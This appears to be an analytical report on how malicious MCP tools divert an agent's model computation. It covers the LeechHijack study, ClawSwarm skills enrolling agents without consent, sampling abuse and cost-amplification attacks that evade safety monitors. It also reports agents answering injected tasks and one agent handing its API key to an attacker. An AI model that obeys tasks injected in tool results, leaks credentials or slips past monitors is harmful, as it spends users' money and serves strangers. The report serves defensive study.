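A weather tool might return 3,000 tokens of atmospheric data when the user wanted to know whether to take an umbrella. The permissions allow this and the user pays for it, but nobody else gains, so the tool is only badly designed. If the publisher padded the results on purpose to run up the user's bill, that would be cost amplification. It would also be misuse within permissions, because it would serve the publisher's purpose. The user cannot tell the publisher's intention from a result, because both tools could return exactly the same text.

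Advertising is harder to classify. If a restaurant tool labels some results as sponsored, a user who keeps using it has arguably agreed to the advertising. If the tool instead instructs the model to recommend one restaurant as though it were the model's own choice, the user gets bad advice without having agreed to it. This is misuse within permissions, but it is hardly compute diversion, because the model uses about as much compute to recommend one restaurant as another. It would become compute diversion if the tool had the agent write reviews of the restaurant and post them elsewhere.

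### ClawSwarm

A network called ClawSwarm offered agents rewards in HBAR, a cryptocurrency, according to a copy of its instructions on the website Implexa. An agent could earn 10 HBAR for each agent it referred, 15 for a review with a set hashtag and 25 for mentioning ClawSwarm on other platforms.

Agents could join ClawSwarm through skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for the AI agent OpenClaw. The security company Manifold linked 30 of these skills to ClawSwarm and reported that they enrolled agents with ClawSwarm's server without asking the users.

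What users could have known varied by skill. The network's own skill, described in ClawHub's *ClawSwarm*, openly offered automatic registration and paid tasks. It also directed the agent to fetch instructions from ClawSwarm's server on a schedule and follow them. A later scan in ClawHub's *ClawSwarm* gives the interval as 30 minutes, or 48 check-ins a day, each of which would use the model. Someone who installed this skill had agreed to join the network, but not to any particular instruction the server might send later.

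ClawHub's *Hedera Data API* describes a data-retrieval skill that included a command to register the agent with ClawSwarm, presented as an integration example. A careful reader would have found the command, and ClawHub's reviewers recommended that the agent get the user's explicit approval before running it.

ClawHub's *Cron Helper*, a skill that helps an agent schedule recurring tasks, is the least transparent of these. Near the end, it advertises ClawSwarm to users who want to coordinate several agents. A machine-readable comment below that gives the addresses for registering an agent and for checking in. The text contains no instruction to register, so whether an agent registered would depend on how it, or the software around it, treated the comment.

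If an agent did register because of that comment, the registration would be misuse that broke no permission, since OpenClaw agents are allowed to contact outside servers. It would serve ClawSwarm, while the user would pay for the model's work and have the agent's details sent to a stranger. ClawSwarm's public documentation doesn't excuse this, because a person looking for help with scheduling would have no reason to read it.

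There is much less evidence that any agent went on to work for ClawSwarm. ClawHub's *ClawSwarm Jobs* advertises a board where agents hire each other with "no humans required", which shows that someone offered paid tasks but not that any agent completed one. Agents were probably not mining cryptocurrency, at least not HBAR, because its network, Hedera, created the whole supply at launch. The recorded installations don't suggest a large workforce either. At one point ClawHub listed none for the ClawSwarm skill and two for another skill with the same registration addresses, though these counts may miss some users. So while ClawSwarm is a good example of enrollment without consent, it is a weak example of stolen computation.

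That other skill is also relevant to the claim that a check has nothing to refuse. It offers to audit the user's machine for leaked passwords and careless file permissions. A scan in ClawHub's *Agent Security* rated it suspicious with high confidence, because an audit of local files gave no reason to contact ClawSwarm. VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus products on the same file, rated it benign. Scanners still disagreed in a later copy of *Agent Security*, where all 65 antivirus vendors found the skill clean but an NVIDIA scanner reported that its behavior did not match its description.

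Both verdicts can be right. The antivirus products looked for malicious code, but the skill contained only short commands and some addresses. The other scanners compared what the skill did with its stated purpose, which permissions leave out. They could do this because the published text included the addresses. If a remote tool sends its extra task only in a result, a reviewer has nothing to compare until the result arrives, and by then the model may already be reading it.

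## How a tool gets an agent to work for someone else

A publisher who wants unpaid work from someone else's agent has to get a task to the agent's model and get the answer back. MCP offers two ways to do this. The server can put the task inside an ordinary tool result, as in LeechHijack, or openly request a model call through sampling.

A publisher who diverts an agent's computation gains nothing until the answer comes back, whereas cost amplification succeeds as soon as the user's bill rises. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) studies cost amplification by an adversary who adds redundant text to tool results so that the model rereads it, at the user's expense, at each later step. A defender against compute diversion has two transfers to look for instead of one, because the task must reach the agent and the answer must return to the publisher.

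### A task inside a tool result

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a tool that formats data. An agent might use such a tool when a user asks it to turn a list of expenses into a table.

1. The agent calls the tool with the list of expenses.
2. The tool makes the table but keeps it for now. It contacts its publisher's server and receives an unrelated task.
3. The tool returns the unrelated task. The host adds it to the context and calls the model, as it does after every tool result.
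4. The model takes the task for a step in the user's request and works out an answer. It calls the tool again, with the answer among the inputs.
5. The tool passes the answer to the publisher and returns the table it had kept.
6. The host calls the model once more. The model reads the table and finishes the user's request.

An honest tool would have returned the table at step 3, and the request would have taken two model calls. The diversion adds a third. The user gets a correct table either way. The tool does almost no extra computing because the work runs on the model the user pays for.

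The publisher's server sends the task while the tool is running, so the publisher can start, change or stop the diversion without releasing a new version. Zhang and colleagues warn that a tool could do only what it claims to do until many people use it. Keeping a tool at a reviewed version therefore helps only if the reviewer noticed that the code can fetch outside text and pass it to the model.

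Zhang and colleagues' formula for the result of a diverting tool is

R′ = f(x) + δ

As before, f(x) is the result the agent expects and δ is the extra task, not the answer to that task or the computation needed to produce it. Zhang and colleagues' tool returns the two parts in separate replies, δ at step 3 and f(x) at step 5. The formula does not include how the answer gets back to the publisher.

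Even a short task is expensive for the user, because the model has to read the whole context an extra time. Suppose the context is *C* tokens long when the tool replies, the unrelated question has *q* tokens, the model's answer *a* tokens and the correct result *r* tokens. With an honest tool, the model reads *C* + *r* tokens after the tool call. With a diverting tool, it first reads *C* + *q* tokens and writes *a*, then reads *C* + *q* + *a* + *r*. The diversion therefore adds *C* + 2*q* + *a* input tokens and *a* output tokens.

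In a hypothetical case where the context has 5,000 tokens, the question 150 and the answer 50, the diversion adds 5,400 tokens. The publisher's question and answer come to 200 tokens. Nearly all the rest of the cost comes from the model rereading the user's own conversation, which prompt caching would make cheaper.

### The set-up of the LeechHijack experiment

Zhang and colleagues took the user's tasks from two public tests, GAIA and GPQA. GAIA tasks require web searches, multi-step problem solving and work with several kinds of media, while GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. For the diverted work, they drew a question at random from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects at levels from high school to professional. The tools belonged to four categories (research and data, browser automation, file systems, and developer tools) that make up 91.5% of the tools on the MCP platform they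 used as a guide.

The four models were DeepSeek-V3.1, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers first tested DeepSeek in three deployments: an agent called OpenManus running locally, OpenManus in the cloud, and two hybrid agents, Pydantic-AI and OWL. They then compared all four models in the local OpenManus agent. This gives seven set-ups, four of them with DeepSeek. The results on success, cost and completion of the user's task cover the other three models only in local OpenManus, so these results do not cover all twelve combinations of model and deployment.

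An attack counted as a success if the agent carried out the extra task and its accuracy on the user's task stayed acceptably close to normal. The researchers did all runs in sandboxes, with tools they had installed themselves. The results therefore cover what happens after an agent calls a malicious tool, but not how often real agents call one.

### What the success rate counts

The average success rate of 77.25% in the paper's abstract is the mean of six results, all from DeepSeek, covering three deployments with GAIA and GPQA as the user's tasks in each. None of the six results is from OWL. The figure comes directly after a list of the four model families and the three deployments, so a reader would naturally take it for an average over all of them.

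| Agent and model | Diverted questions answered correctly, GAIA | Diverted questions answered correctly, GPQA | User's tasks completed, honest tools | User's tasks completed, diverting tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenManus (local), DeepSeek | 67.91% | 75.23% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| OpenManus (local), Qwen | 65.00% | not reported | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| OpenManus (local), GPT-4o | 75.61% | not reported | 46.7% | 44.5% |
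| OpenManus (local), Gemini | 43.62% | not reported | 49.6% | 57.3% |
| OpenManus (cloud), DeepSeek | 79.56% | 76.83% | 70.9% | 68.4% |
| Pydantic-AI (hybrid), DeepSeek | 86.84% | 77.14% | 63.7% | 51.5% |
| OWL (hybrid), DeepSeek | not reported | not reported | 78.2% | 79.0% |

(The last two columns are simple averages of the seven results that Zhang and colleagues give for each set-up.)

On GAIA, the attack averages 63.0% across the four models in the local agent, which is the fairer summary of how it performs across model families. Gemini is well below the rest at 43.62%.

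The percentages measure correct answers to the MMLU questions, so an agent that spent the user's tokens on a question and got it wrong counts as a failure. The figures therefore probably understate how often the attack used the user's tokens. They can also slightly overstate the attack's success, because each MMLU question has four options and a blind guess is right a quarter of the time.

Some loss of accuracy is expected even when the agent does all the work. DeepSeek's developers report 87.10% on MMLU under normal conditions, so 77.25% is about nine-tenths of the model's published score. GPT-4o kept 85% of its published score, Qwen 80% and Gemini only 52%. Gemini may have ignored the extra question more often, or answered it badly with somebody else's task filling most of its context. The accuracy figure doesn't show which happened. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models differ in how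 strongly they depend on context, which is compatible with either explanation.

The two OpenManus rows with DeepSeek use the same agent and model but differ in where the software runs, which should have little effect on how the model responds to a line of text. Yet the rate on GAIA was 67.91% locally and 79.56% in the cloud. Differences of around ten points between other rows may be no more meaningful than this one.

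### The cost in tokens and time

Zhang and colleagues report that the diverted work generally used more than 6,000 tokens per user task, on average 18.62% of the tokens that the same request used with benign tools. Most of these tokens were context that the model had to reread, and only a small part were the text of the answers, as expected from the arithmetic above.

The figure of 6,000 is a fair description of the overall averages in their results, since 10 of the 14 exceed it. The figures for single categories of tools are lower, with a median of about 5,200 and only 22 of 49 above 6,000. Half of the overall averages are higher than every category figure they should summarize, which is impossible for an ordinary average. The most likely reason is that the category figures are for a single diversion, while the overall averages add up all the diversions in a user's task, since the tools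 could divert the agent more than once.

The 18.62% figure compares the diverted work with a normal run. The change in the user's total consumption is measured separately. It also averages an increase of about 18% over the fourteen comparisons, but ranges from a 10% fall (Qwen on GAIA) to a 53% rise (the cloud agent on GPQA).

Total token consumption fell in 8 of the 49 comparisons by category, even though the agent was doing extra work. Zhang and colleagues examined the logs and attribute the drops to changes in the model's path. An agent looking for a fact on the web may need three searches in one run and nine in another, and an interruption can push it toward the shorter path. Answering the diverted question still used thousands of tokens in those runs, but a user who compared two monthly bills might find no increase.

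The effect on time was smaller, with an average delay of 3.33%, or 3.02 seconds per diversion. Run times varied far more than this even without diversion. When the DeepSeek agent used honest research tools on GAIA tasks, a run took 118.9 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 121.8 seconds. In six of the fourteen overall comparisons, the agents were faster with the diverting tools than without them, and OWL was faster on both tests. The experiment supports the claim that a user would not notice a slowdown, but it is too noisy to establish a figure as precise as 3.33%.

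### The effect on the user's own task

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the diversion leaves the agent's main task intact, which is reasonable for most of the set-ups in the table. The local DeepSeek agent completed practically the same share of its tasks, the cloud version's share fell by about two percentage points, and OWL's rose by one. The groups of tasks were also small. In one category, the drop in completion rate from 62.07% to 58.62% fits a change from 18 to 17 correct out of 29.

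Pydantic-AI is the exception, as its completion rate fell in six of seven comparisons and by 12 points on average, from 63.7% to 51.5%. It also did best on the diverted GAIA questions, at 86.84%. One set-up is not enough to show that the two results are connected, but an agent that takes up someone else's questions more readily could plausibly lose track of its user's task more often. A 12-point drop is hard to call negligible, and it doesn't support the claim that the user receives normal service.

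The paper's summary of these results also conflicts with its data. According to the summary, accuracy fell most for Gemini, by 8%, and rose by 6% for Qwen and 5.5% for the GPT model. But in the detailed results, Gemini improved in six of seven comparisons, while Qwen got worse in four and GPT-4o in five, so the summary seems to have the signs reversed. Gemini's improvement is also doubtful, since there is no good reason why an irrelevant exam question would help an agent browse the web.

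Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they diverted the agents only to MMLU questions, which a model can answer in one step from what it already knows. They did not try tasks that need several steps and tools, and they expect a lower success rate on those.

### Whether newer models would do the same

All four models date from 2024 or 2025. No published study appears to have replicated LeechHijack on a model released in 2026, so it is unclear how often a current agent would take on the extra task.

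Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the closest later evidence in *A2M*, which appeared in September 2026 but also tested models from 2025. They automated the design of malicious MCP tools in which the attacker controlled both the description and the returned text. They optimized the tools against GLM-4.6, then tried them unchanged on four other models. The agents worked on tasks from a set of 95 everyday jobs, such as travel planning and shopping, and could choose from 527 tools on 70 servers. The attackers had four aims: to leak private data, change files without authorization, derail the agent's reasoning, and run up the cost.

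The attack succeeded completely against GLM-4.6 in 65.9% of the tasks where the aim was to leak data, 64.3% where it was to change files and 92.9% where it was to derail the agent. GPT-5, the stronger model, called the malicious tool in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of tasks but mostly ignored its instructions. It never leaked data or changed files, and it went off course in 22.0% of tasks.

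That is encouraging, but it only partly applies to compute diversion. The attackers had tuned their tools on GLM-4.6, and tools tuned on GPT-5 might have worked better against it. More importantly, developers train models to refuse requests like leaking files, while answering an exam question is harmless in itself. In *A2M*, the attack aimed at raising costs doubled GPT-5's token use even though the attacks aimed at theft and sabotage failed every time, which hints that this difference matters. Some of the increase may have an innocent cause, because the malicious tool replaced a useful one and the agent may have used tokens looking for a substitute.

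DeepSeek-V3.1 appears in both studies. In *A2M*, it leaked data in 35.1% of tasks and changed files in 28.9%, while in LeechHijack it correctly answered 68–87% of the diverted questions. This gap is consistent with models resisting harmful instructions more than irrelevant ones, but the studies used different agents, tools and measures, and the *A2M* tools were not tuned on DeepSeek. Neither study tested the explanation directly by giving a current model both kinds of instruction through the same tool.

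### Sampling, or asking for the model openly

An MCP server can also request text from the user's language model, through a feature called sampling. Unit 42 gives the example of a tool that summarizes files. The server reads the file, requests a three-point summary from the user's model, and returns the result. This summary is much better than one the server's own software could produce, and the server's operator doesn't have to pay for a model.

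The mechanism changed in July 2026. Previously, a server could send the client a request over a connection that stayed open. In the current version, described in Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026), the server puts the request in its reply to a tool call. When the client calls the summarizing tool, instead of a summary it receives a notice that the server needs input, with a prompt attached. The client runs the prompt on the user's model, then repeats the original tool call with the model's answer included. The server uses the answer to finish the job.

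A request contains the prompt and a maximum length for the answer. It can also include general instructions for the model and the server's preferences on cost, speed and intelligence, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The server can suggest a model, but the client chooses which one to use. By default, the model receives the prompt without any of the user's conversation.

Under the specification, clients should show the user the prompt in each sampling request, let the user edit or reject it, and show the user the model's answer before the server receives it. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation, not a requirement, so a client that approves every sampling request automatically goes against the recommendation but still conforms to the protocol.

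The limits on quantity are similarly weak. The client must respect the maximum length in the request, but the server sets that maximum, and it covers only the text the model writes in one answer. The specification recommends, but doesn't require, that clients also limit how often a server can send requests, and it doesn't give a figure for that limit.

Sampling can also go well beyond a single question. If the client supports it, the server can supply tools for the model to use. The model calls a tool, the server runs it and sends a new request with the result added, and the exchange continues until the server has the result it needs. In effect, the server runs an agent on the user's account. Each round resends the growing history, so the cost rises as it does in the ordinary loop. The specification recommends that both sides limit the number of rounds and calls for the user to approve each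 one, so a long task would need many approvals.

*When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists "sampling abuse" by malicious servers under both tools and resources (files or other data that a server offers for reading). A host could therefore receive a sampling request when it opens a document, even if the agent never calls one of the server's tools.

### Unit 42's hidden story

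Unit 42 tested how a server could abuse sampling in a coding assistant that supports it. It did not name the product, saying that others may have the same problem. The researchers turned a demonstration server, which Anthropic had published to exercise all of MCP's features, into a code summarizer. When the user asked the assistant to summarize a source file, the server used sampling to request the summary, which is a legitimate use, but added a request for a piece of fiction to the same prompt.

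The model wrote a normal summary of the code and a story. The server received both, but the user saw only the summary. Unit 42 estimates the extra text at about 1,000 words, all charged to the user's account.

The user did not see the story because the assistant summarized the tool's raw output instead of displaying it, and the summary omitted the story, which was unrelated to the user's question. A user could have found the story in the server's console output, but someone who has just received a satisfactory answer has little reason to look there.

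Unit 42 notes that other clients may behave differently. Some may show the full text or warn about it. The test used one prompt in one product, so it gives no success rate to compare with those of Zhang and colleagues. It does show that the user review in the specification can fail in real software. The extra request was in the prompt, and the story was in the model's answer, which passed through the client before reaching the server. A client that displayed either one in full would have given the user a fair chance to notice.

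The same server could do more than use up tokens. In two further tests, Unit 42 used sampling to plant an instruction that changed how the assistant replied for the rest of the conversation, and to have the assistant write a file the user hadn't asked for.

### The retirement of sampling

The maintainers deprecated sampling in July 2026, but it is still part of MCP. New software should not adopt it, and existing software should move to other methods. Because a deprecated feature must stay in MCP for at least twelve months, sampling cannot be removed before the end of July 2027.

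Sampling may keep working for longer than that. Under the timetable in the Model Context Protocol proposal that led to the decision, every version released within the first year keeps the feature and has its own year of support. If a version came out in July 2027, just inside the limit, software that used it could rely on sampling until the middle of 2028. The timetable assumed a support policy that was still a proposal at the time.

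The proposal gives three main reasons for retiring sampling: few clients had ever supported it, it was difficult to implement correctly, and servers could call a model provider themselves. Security appears later, as an added benefit. The proposal calls sampling the most security-sensitive of the three features it retires and mentions prompt injection and data theft, but not the theft of computation.

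Low adoption also means that few users were ever exposed. A client has to declare support for sampling before a server may use it, so Unit 42's trick cannot work on a client without the feature. But developers can still build sampling into their clients. MCP publishes software kits, ready-made code for writing clients and servers. According to the Python kit's guide, Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, the kit still implements every retired feature and now issues a warning. The Ruby kit's documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Sampling*, describes sampling as fully supported for connections that use the November 2025 version. Anyone running an older client that supports sampling still has the feature, and there is no deadline for switching it off.

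The guide to the TypeScript kit, also called *Sampling*, tells publishers to call a model provider directly from the server with their own API key instead. The publisher of an honest summarizer will then pay for its summaries or charge users for them. This is less convenient for small publishers, who could previously offer a clever tool at no cost to themselves. But it gives everyone a clearer rule, since a tool that follows the new advice has no reason to request the user's model.

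### What the client can see

The two routes lead to the same kind of loss but leave different traces in the client.

| | Tool result | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| How the task arrives | As text in an ordinary result | As a prompt in a labeled request |
| Who starts the model call | The host, which calls the model after every result | The client, because the server asked |
| What the model reads | The whole context, plus the task | The server's prompt, and by default nothing else |
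| How the answer leaves | In the inputs of a later tool call | In the client's reply to the server |
| Which agents it can reach | Any agent that uses tools | Only those whose client supports sampling |

With sampling, the client can identify which server is requesting computation and how long an answer it is requesting. The client can count the requests against that server, limit them, or refuse them. Since the change of July 2026, each request arrives in the reply to a particular call, so the client can also identify which of its own actions led to the request.

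Knowing that a server made a request doesn't reveal whether the request includes work the user didn't want. Unit 42's server made a single request for a code summary, which the user wanted, and added an instruction to write a story. Counting requests would not have revealed the problem. The length of the answer might have, if someone knew roughly how long a code summary should be.

When a tool result carries an unrelated task, there is no separate request for the client to count. The host would have called the model after the tool replied anyway, and no field or label marks the call as serving the publisher. The task and its answer both pass through the client as text, but to recognize the task as unrelated, a person or program has to read that text and judge whether it belongs to the user's request. Zhang and colleagues got mixed results on how well programs do this.

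A person has the best chance to notice the misuse at the second tool call. If the host asks for approval and shows the inputs, the user in the example would see that an agent formatting expenses is about to send a formatting tool the answer to an exam question, which would look strange to anyone who read it. But Song and colleagues found in their interviews that many people stop reading such requests after the first few.

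The routes also differ in how much the publisher gets for the user's money. In LeechHijack, a multiple-choice answer typically used around 5,000 of the user's tokens, because the model processed the whole conversation again for each answer. In Unit 42's test, 1,000 words of new text would use perhaps 1,300 tokens, plus a short prompt. A publisher who wants a lot of text would do much better with sampling, as long as the client supports it and nobody reads the requests.

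As clients drop sampling, they will lose the route on which they could most easily have counted and limited what each server asked for. Dishonest publishers will still be able to put requests in tool results, a route that works on every agent and doesn't label the requests as such. No version of the protocol could remove this route, because tools exist to return text to the model.

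## What the diverted computation costs and what it is worth

A user whose agent answers one exam question for a stranger loses about 6,000 tokens. Whether a tool's publisher would divert an agent this way depends on what the answer is worth and whether there is a cheaper way to get it. Attackers can spend someone else's money on a language model in several ways, which differ in what the attacker has and wants.

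| | The attacker wants the model's answers | The attacker wants the victim's costs to rise |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker publishes a tool that the agent calls | Compute diversion | Cost amplification |
| The attacker holds a key, a cloud account or the address of an open endpoint | LLMjacking | Cost harvesting |

Both entries in the bottom row are forms of stolen model access. Someone with a stolen key sends prompts straight to the model and can often choose which model to use. A publisher who diverts computation doesn't have the key and can reach the model only through the user's agent.

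With cost amplification, the publisher gets nothing useful from the model. A competitor or a blackmailer might still want a victim's costs to rise, and a publisher who charges for each tool call would earn more if the agent had to call six times. *MCP-38* (2026) lists threats to MCP systems, including "Resource Exhaustion / Denial of Wallet", in which an adversary uses chains of tools to set off unbounded model calls until the service degrades. This is amplification, because a publisher who diverts computation would rather the service kept running.

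### A tool that lengthens the agent's path

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built tool servers that lead an agent to the right answer by a long and expensive path. They modified honest servers, changing only the descriptions of the tool's inputs and the messages it returns, both of which the model reads. The tool's name and final result stayed the same.

When the agent calls such a tool, the server withholds the result and replies that the job is in progress. The model has to call again, and each call must include a long list that serves only to make the model generate text. After a set number of rounds, the server returns the real result and the agent answers the user.

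The repetition matters because providers cap the length of each reply. In this experiment, the cap was 16,384 tokens. Earlier attacks of this kind provoked a single very long reply, so the cap limited the damage. An attack spread over *n* replies can use up to *n* times as many tokens. Zhou and colleagues allowed a rival attack six tool calls, the same number as their own, which implies a ceiling of about 98,000 tokens. Their highest average was 90,298.

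The experiment used 464 requests from two public tests of tool use, ToolBench and BFCL, with the tools wrapped as 185 MCP servers. Every request needed only one tool. An automated search tried small edits to each server's text and kept those that lengthened the agent's path without spoiling the answer.

| Model | Output tokens, honest server | Output tokens, malicious server | Increase | Tasks solved, honest server | Attack worked and task solved |
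|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 260 | 81,830 | 315× | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 638 | 65,273 | 102× | 94.6% | 80.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 634 | 63,694 | 100× | 95.0% | 83.1% |
| Mistral Large | 127 | 61,354 | 483× | 90.8% | 81.2% |
| Llama-DeepSeek 70B | 197 | 65,546 | 333× | 86.6% | 78.9% |
| Seed 32B | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66× | 90.4% | 84.3% |

Averaged over both tests, the last column is about nine percentage points lower than the one before it. The attack reduced the user's accuracy by at most that much, and probably by less, because the last column also leaves out runs in which the model solved the task without taking the long path.

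The largest increase, 658 times, was for Mistral Large on BFCL. It is so large partly because the model wrote only 87 tokens per request with the honest server. Zhou and colleagues counted only output tokens, but the model also processes its earlier output again as input on each later call. If it writes 60,000 tokens in six equal lists and the host keeps them all in the context, the later calls add 210,000 input tokens.

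The agents in the LeechHijack experiment used between 45,000 and 118,000 tokens on an average GAIA task with benign tools. An extra 270,000 tokens would make such a task three to seven times as long, which is serious but far less than 658 times. The cost attack in *A2M* only doubled GPT-5's token use. Zhou and colleagues tested six older models in a simulator with fixed tool replies, so the effect on a current commercial agent is uncertain.

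When an organization runs its own models, the harm spreads to other users of the same hardware. The attack raised energy use by a factor of 100 to 560. It also filled 35–74% of the GPU memory reserved for ongoing conversations, compared with typically less than 1% for normal requests. An ordinary workload running at the same time slowed to about half its usual speed.

The safety monitors in the experiment flagged fewer than 3% of these runs. Two were models trained to recognize unsafe content, and a long list of numbers contains none. The third used the agent's own model to decide whether to stop, and it almost never chose to, presumably because the list looked like a requirement of the tool. Caps on tokens and tool calls limited the loss but did not reliably stop the attack.

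### Stolen keys and open endpoints

Sysdig, a cloud security company, defines LLMjacking as the unauthorized use of cloud-hosted models through compromised credentials, APIs or exposed endpoints. The first documented cases date from mid-2024. By 2026, LLMjacking had become a trade with its own specialists.

TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes an investigation by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. One group of attackers, which Google calls UNC6993, obtained API keys, then tried to create more keys and enable more services in the victims' cloud projects. The charges passed $100,000. TechRadar claims that costs can reach six figures in six minutes, but in the passage it quotes, Google says only that they accumulated "quickly".

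Google also found that some groups break into companies while others, known as "LLM Mixers", pool the stolen access and resell it to subscribers. Unit 42 describes similar businesses, which it calls "transfer stations", many of them advertised on Chinese-language marketplaces. In cases Unit 42 handled, attackers connected stolen credentials to a transfer station within minutes, and the victims were charged nearly a million dollars before anyone stopped the abuse.

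CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes one such theft. In May 2026, an attacker with a long-term key to a company's cloud account tried to call its language models and received an error, because nobody had filled in the form the provider requires before granting access. The attacker then obtained administrator rights and apparently filled in the form. The attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the provider's rate limits took effect. CrowdStrike does not report how much the requests cost.

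CrowdStrike distinguishes LLMjacking from cost harvesting, in which attackers deliberately push a victim's AI services beyond normal use to cause financial harm. Shivam explains in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* that the difference lies in what attackers do with the access. LLMjackers want to use the model, and the victim's bill is a by-product. CrowdStrike's definition doesn't specify how the attacker drives up the cost, so using a malicious tool like those in *Beyond Max Tokens* could also count as cost harvesting.

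A bill alone doesn't show whether an attacker was reselling the computation or only running up the victim's costs, since 200,000 requests cost the same either way. CrowdStrike inferred the purpose of the May attack from the requests, which varied widely in length, went to many different models and produced many kinds of error, as one would expect if a reseller was passing on requests from its own customers. The attacker also sent tiny test messages, apparently to check that the service was still running. Someone who only wanted to run up the bill would have had less reason to do this.

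CrowdStrike names cost harvesting as the most common technique in its "impact" category, which made up 8% of the AI-related techniques it observed in the year to June 2026. That figure doesn't measure how many companies cost harvesting affected. CrowdStrike also goes directly from discussing cost harvesting to discussing financially motivated theft of model access, so some of the incidents behind the figure may be LLMjacking instead.

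Attackers don't need a key to use an unprotected AI service. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* describes a honeypot, a decoy system, that the security company Symantec disguised as such a service. The operators of an automated attack tool took it for a real model and sent it their full instructions, which were to look for new targets, break in, steal credentials and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The request also contained about 74 tool definitions, which a real victim's model would have processed at the victim's expense.

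The honeypot received more than 127,000 requests from outside. Most were reconnaissance, attempts to use stolen keys, or searches for exposed configuration files, so the figure measures interest in open endpoints more than computation anyone would have lost. Zenity Labs' *bring your own agent hijacking exposed ai backends to power offensive operations* describes three operators who used its decoys as working models between March and May 2026. Two ran automated tools for finding security weaknesses, and the third ran a coding agent to help take apart web software.

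### Three weeks on METR's key

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, reported a theft it had failed to notice (METR, 2026). In March 2026, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud machine behind a login page. The researcher had left an AI to write most of the software, and a flaw in it silently turned off the login. An attacker found the machine and asked one of the agents for its API key, which the agent provided.

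The attacker used the key for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000, or nearly $29,000 a day. METR missed this partly because its own experiments use huge numbers of tokens and its staff had grown used to spurious error messages about usage limits. Not everyone could see on the internal dashboard which requests had hit those limits. METR also got the tokens for free, so it received no bill that might have alerted staff, and at the time it could not set a spending limit on that kind of key.

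Infosecurity Magazine points out that the $600,000 is a commercial value and that METR did not lose this money. The models' developer had donated the credits, although it still had to supply the computation.

Other victims do get the bill. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that three developers in Mexico usually paid about $180 a month for AI services. In February 2026, somebody apparently obtained their Google key, and two days of use cost about $82,000. The developers said Google had not offered to reduce the charge. Unit 42 warns that victims have very little chance of recovering such money.

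### What a diverted answer is worth

Zhang and colleagues call LeechHijack a "monetizable attack vector". Their threat model bases the attacker's economic motive on the measurable cost of hijacked computation, in tokens or processor time. But the user bears that cost, and the attacker may gain much less than the user loses.

The attacker's gain is whatever they would otherwise have paid for the same answers. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* gives prices for estimating this. The security company Bitsight followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026 and found a reseller offering GLM, a family of openly available models, at $0.053 per million input tokens, compared with the official price of $1.12.

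Suppose a publisher diverts agents a million times, each diversion uses 6,000 tokens, and sending the same question directly to the model would use 300, including the answer. The 300 is an assumption, but a multiple-choice question is rarely much longer.

| A million questions | Tokens | At the official price | At the reseller's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted, paid for by the users | 6 billion | $6,720 | n/a |
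| Asked directly, paid for by the attacker | 300 million | $336 | $16 |

The users lose $20 for every dollar the attacker saves compared with the official price, and over $400 for every dollar saved compared with the reseller's price. These figures use the input price for all tokens, which is a fair approximation for the diverted questions because most of their tokens are context that the model rereads. Charging output tokens at their own price would raise both bills somewhat, and prompt caching would lower the users' bill.

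Even $336 overstates what the diverted answers are worth, because they are less accurate. If GLM kept about nine-tenths of its usual accuracy, as DeepSeek did, an attacker could buy the same number of correct answers directly for about $300, or for $14 from the reseller.

The publisher has to subtract from this the cost of writing a useful tool, attracting users and running a server. If each of postmark-mcp's 1,643 downloads had represented an active user whose agent answered one diverted question a day, the publisher would have saved about $17 a month at the official price, or less than a dollar at the reseller's, while each user would have lost 20 cents a month.

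A more expensive model would raise all these figures in proportion, but the ratio of the users' loss to the attacker's gain would stay the same, because a diverted question would still use 6,000 tokens and need only 300. A publisher would need about 1.8 billion diversions at GLM's official price to save the $600,000 that the METR thief consumed with one key.

The reseller's price needs some caution because the cheap tokens may not be equivalent to the official ones. Unit 42 warns that buyers may have their requests sent to inferior models and their sessions searched for sensitive data. Some tokens are cheap because they are stolen. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes sellers who openly advertise stolen login sessions and others who exploit free trials. A publisher selling diverted computation would have to compete with these sellers while offering a slower and less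 accurate service.

### Why an attacker might still do it

Besides saving money, an attacker may want to stay anonymous. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* explains that providers close accounts linked to malicious activity and that payments leave a trail for investigators. A diverted question reaches the provider from the user's account, which hides the attacker from the provider. However, the attacker has to publish a tool under some name and run a server that sends the questions and collects the answers, and both leave evidence. Intezer lists five other ways to use a model without an ordinary paid account, including leaked keys, open servers and services that accept bitcoin. Criminals can also run an open model on a rented machine, where no provider checks their requests. These methods offer similar or better anonymity with less work.

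A better reason to divert computation is to gain access to a model that the attacker cannot buy. Some American models are unavailable in mainland China, for example. But the gray market is a strong alternative to diversion there too. According to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, which draws on a report by the think tank ChinaTalk, developers in China can buy tokens for Anthropic's Claude at as little as 10% of the usual price. A publisher who relied on diversion would also have to use whichever model the user was running.

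Answers from an unreleased model could be worth far more than their price in tokens, because resellers may have no access to the model. In May 2026, hackers who may have been looking for access to the most advanced models probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff. METR keeps the credentials for unreleased models behind stricter barriers than the key it lost in March, but a diverting tool would not need those credentials if an agent running on such a model called it. Organizations with early access to models therefore have more reason than most to restrict third-party tools.

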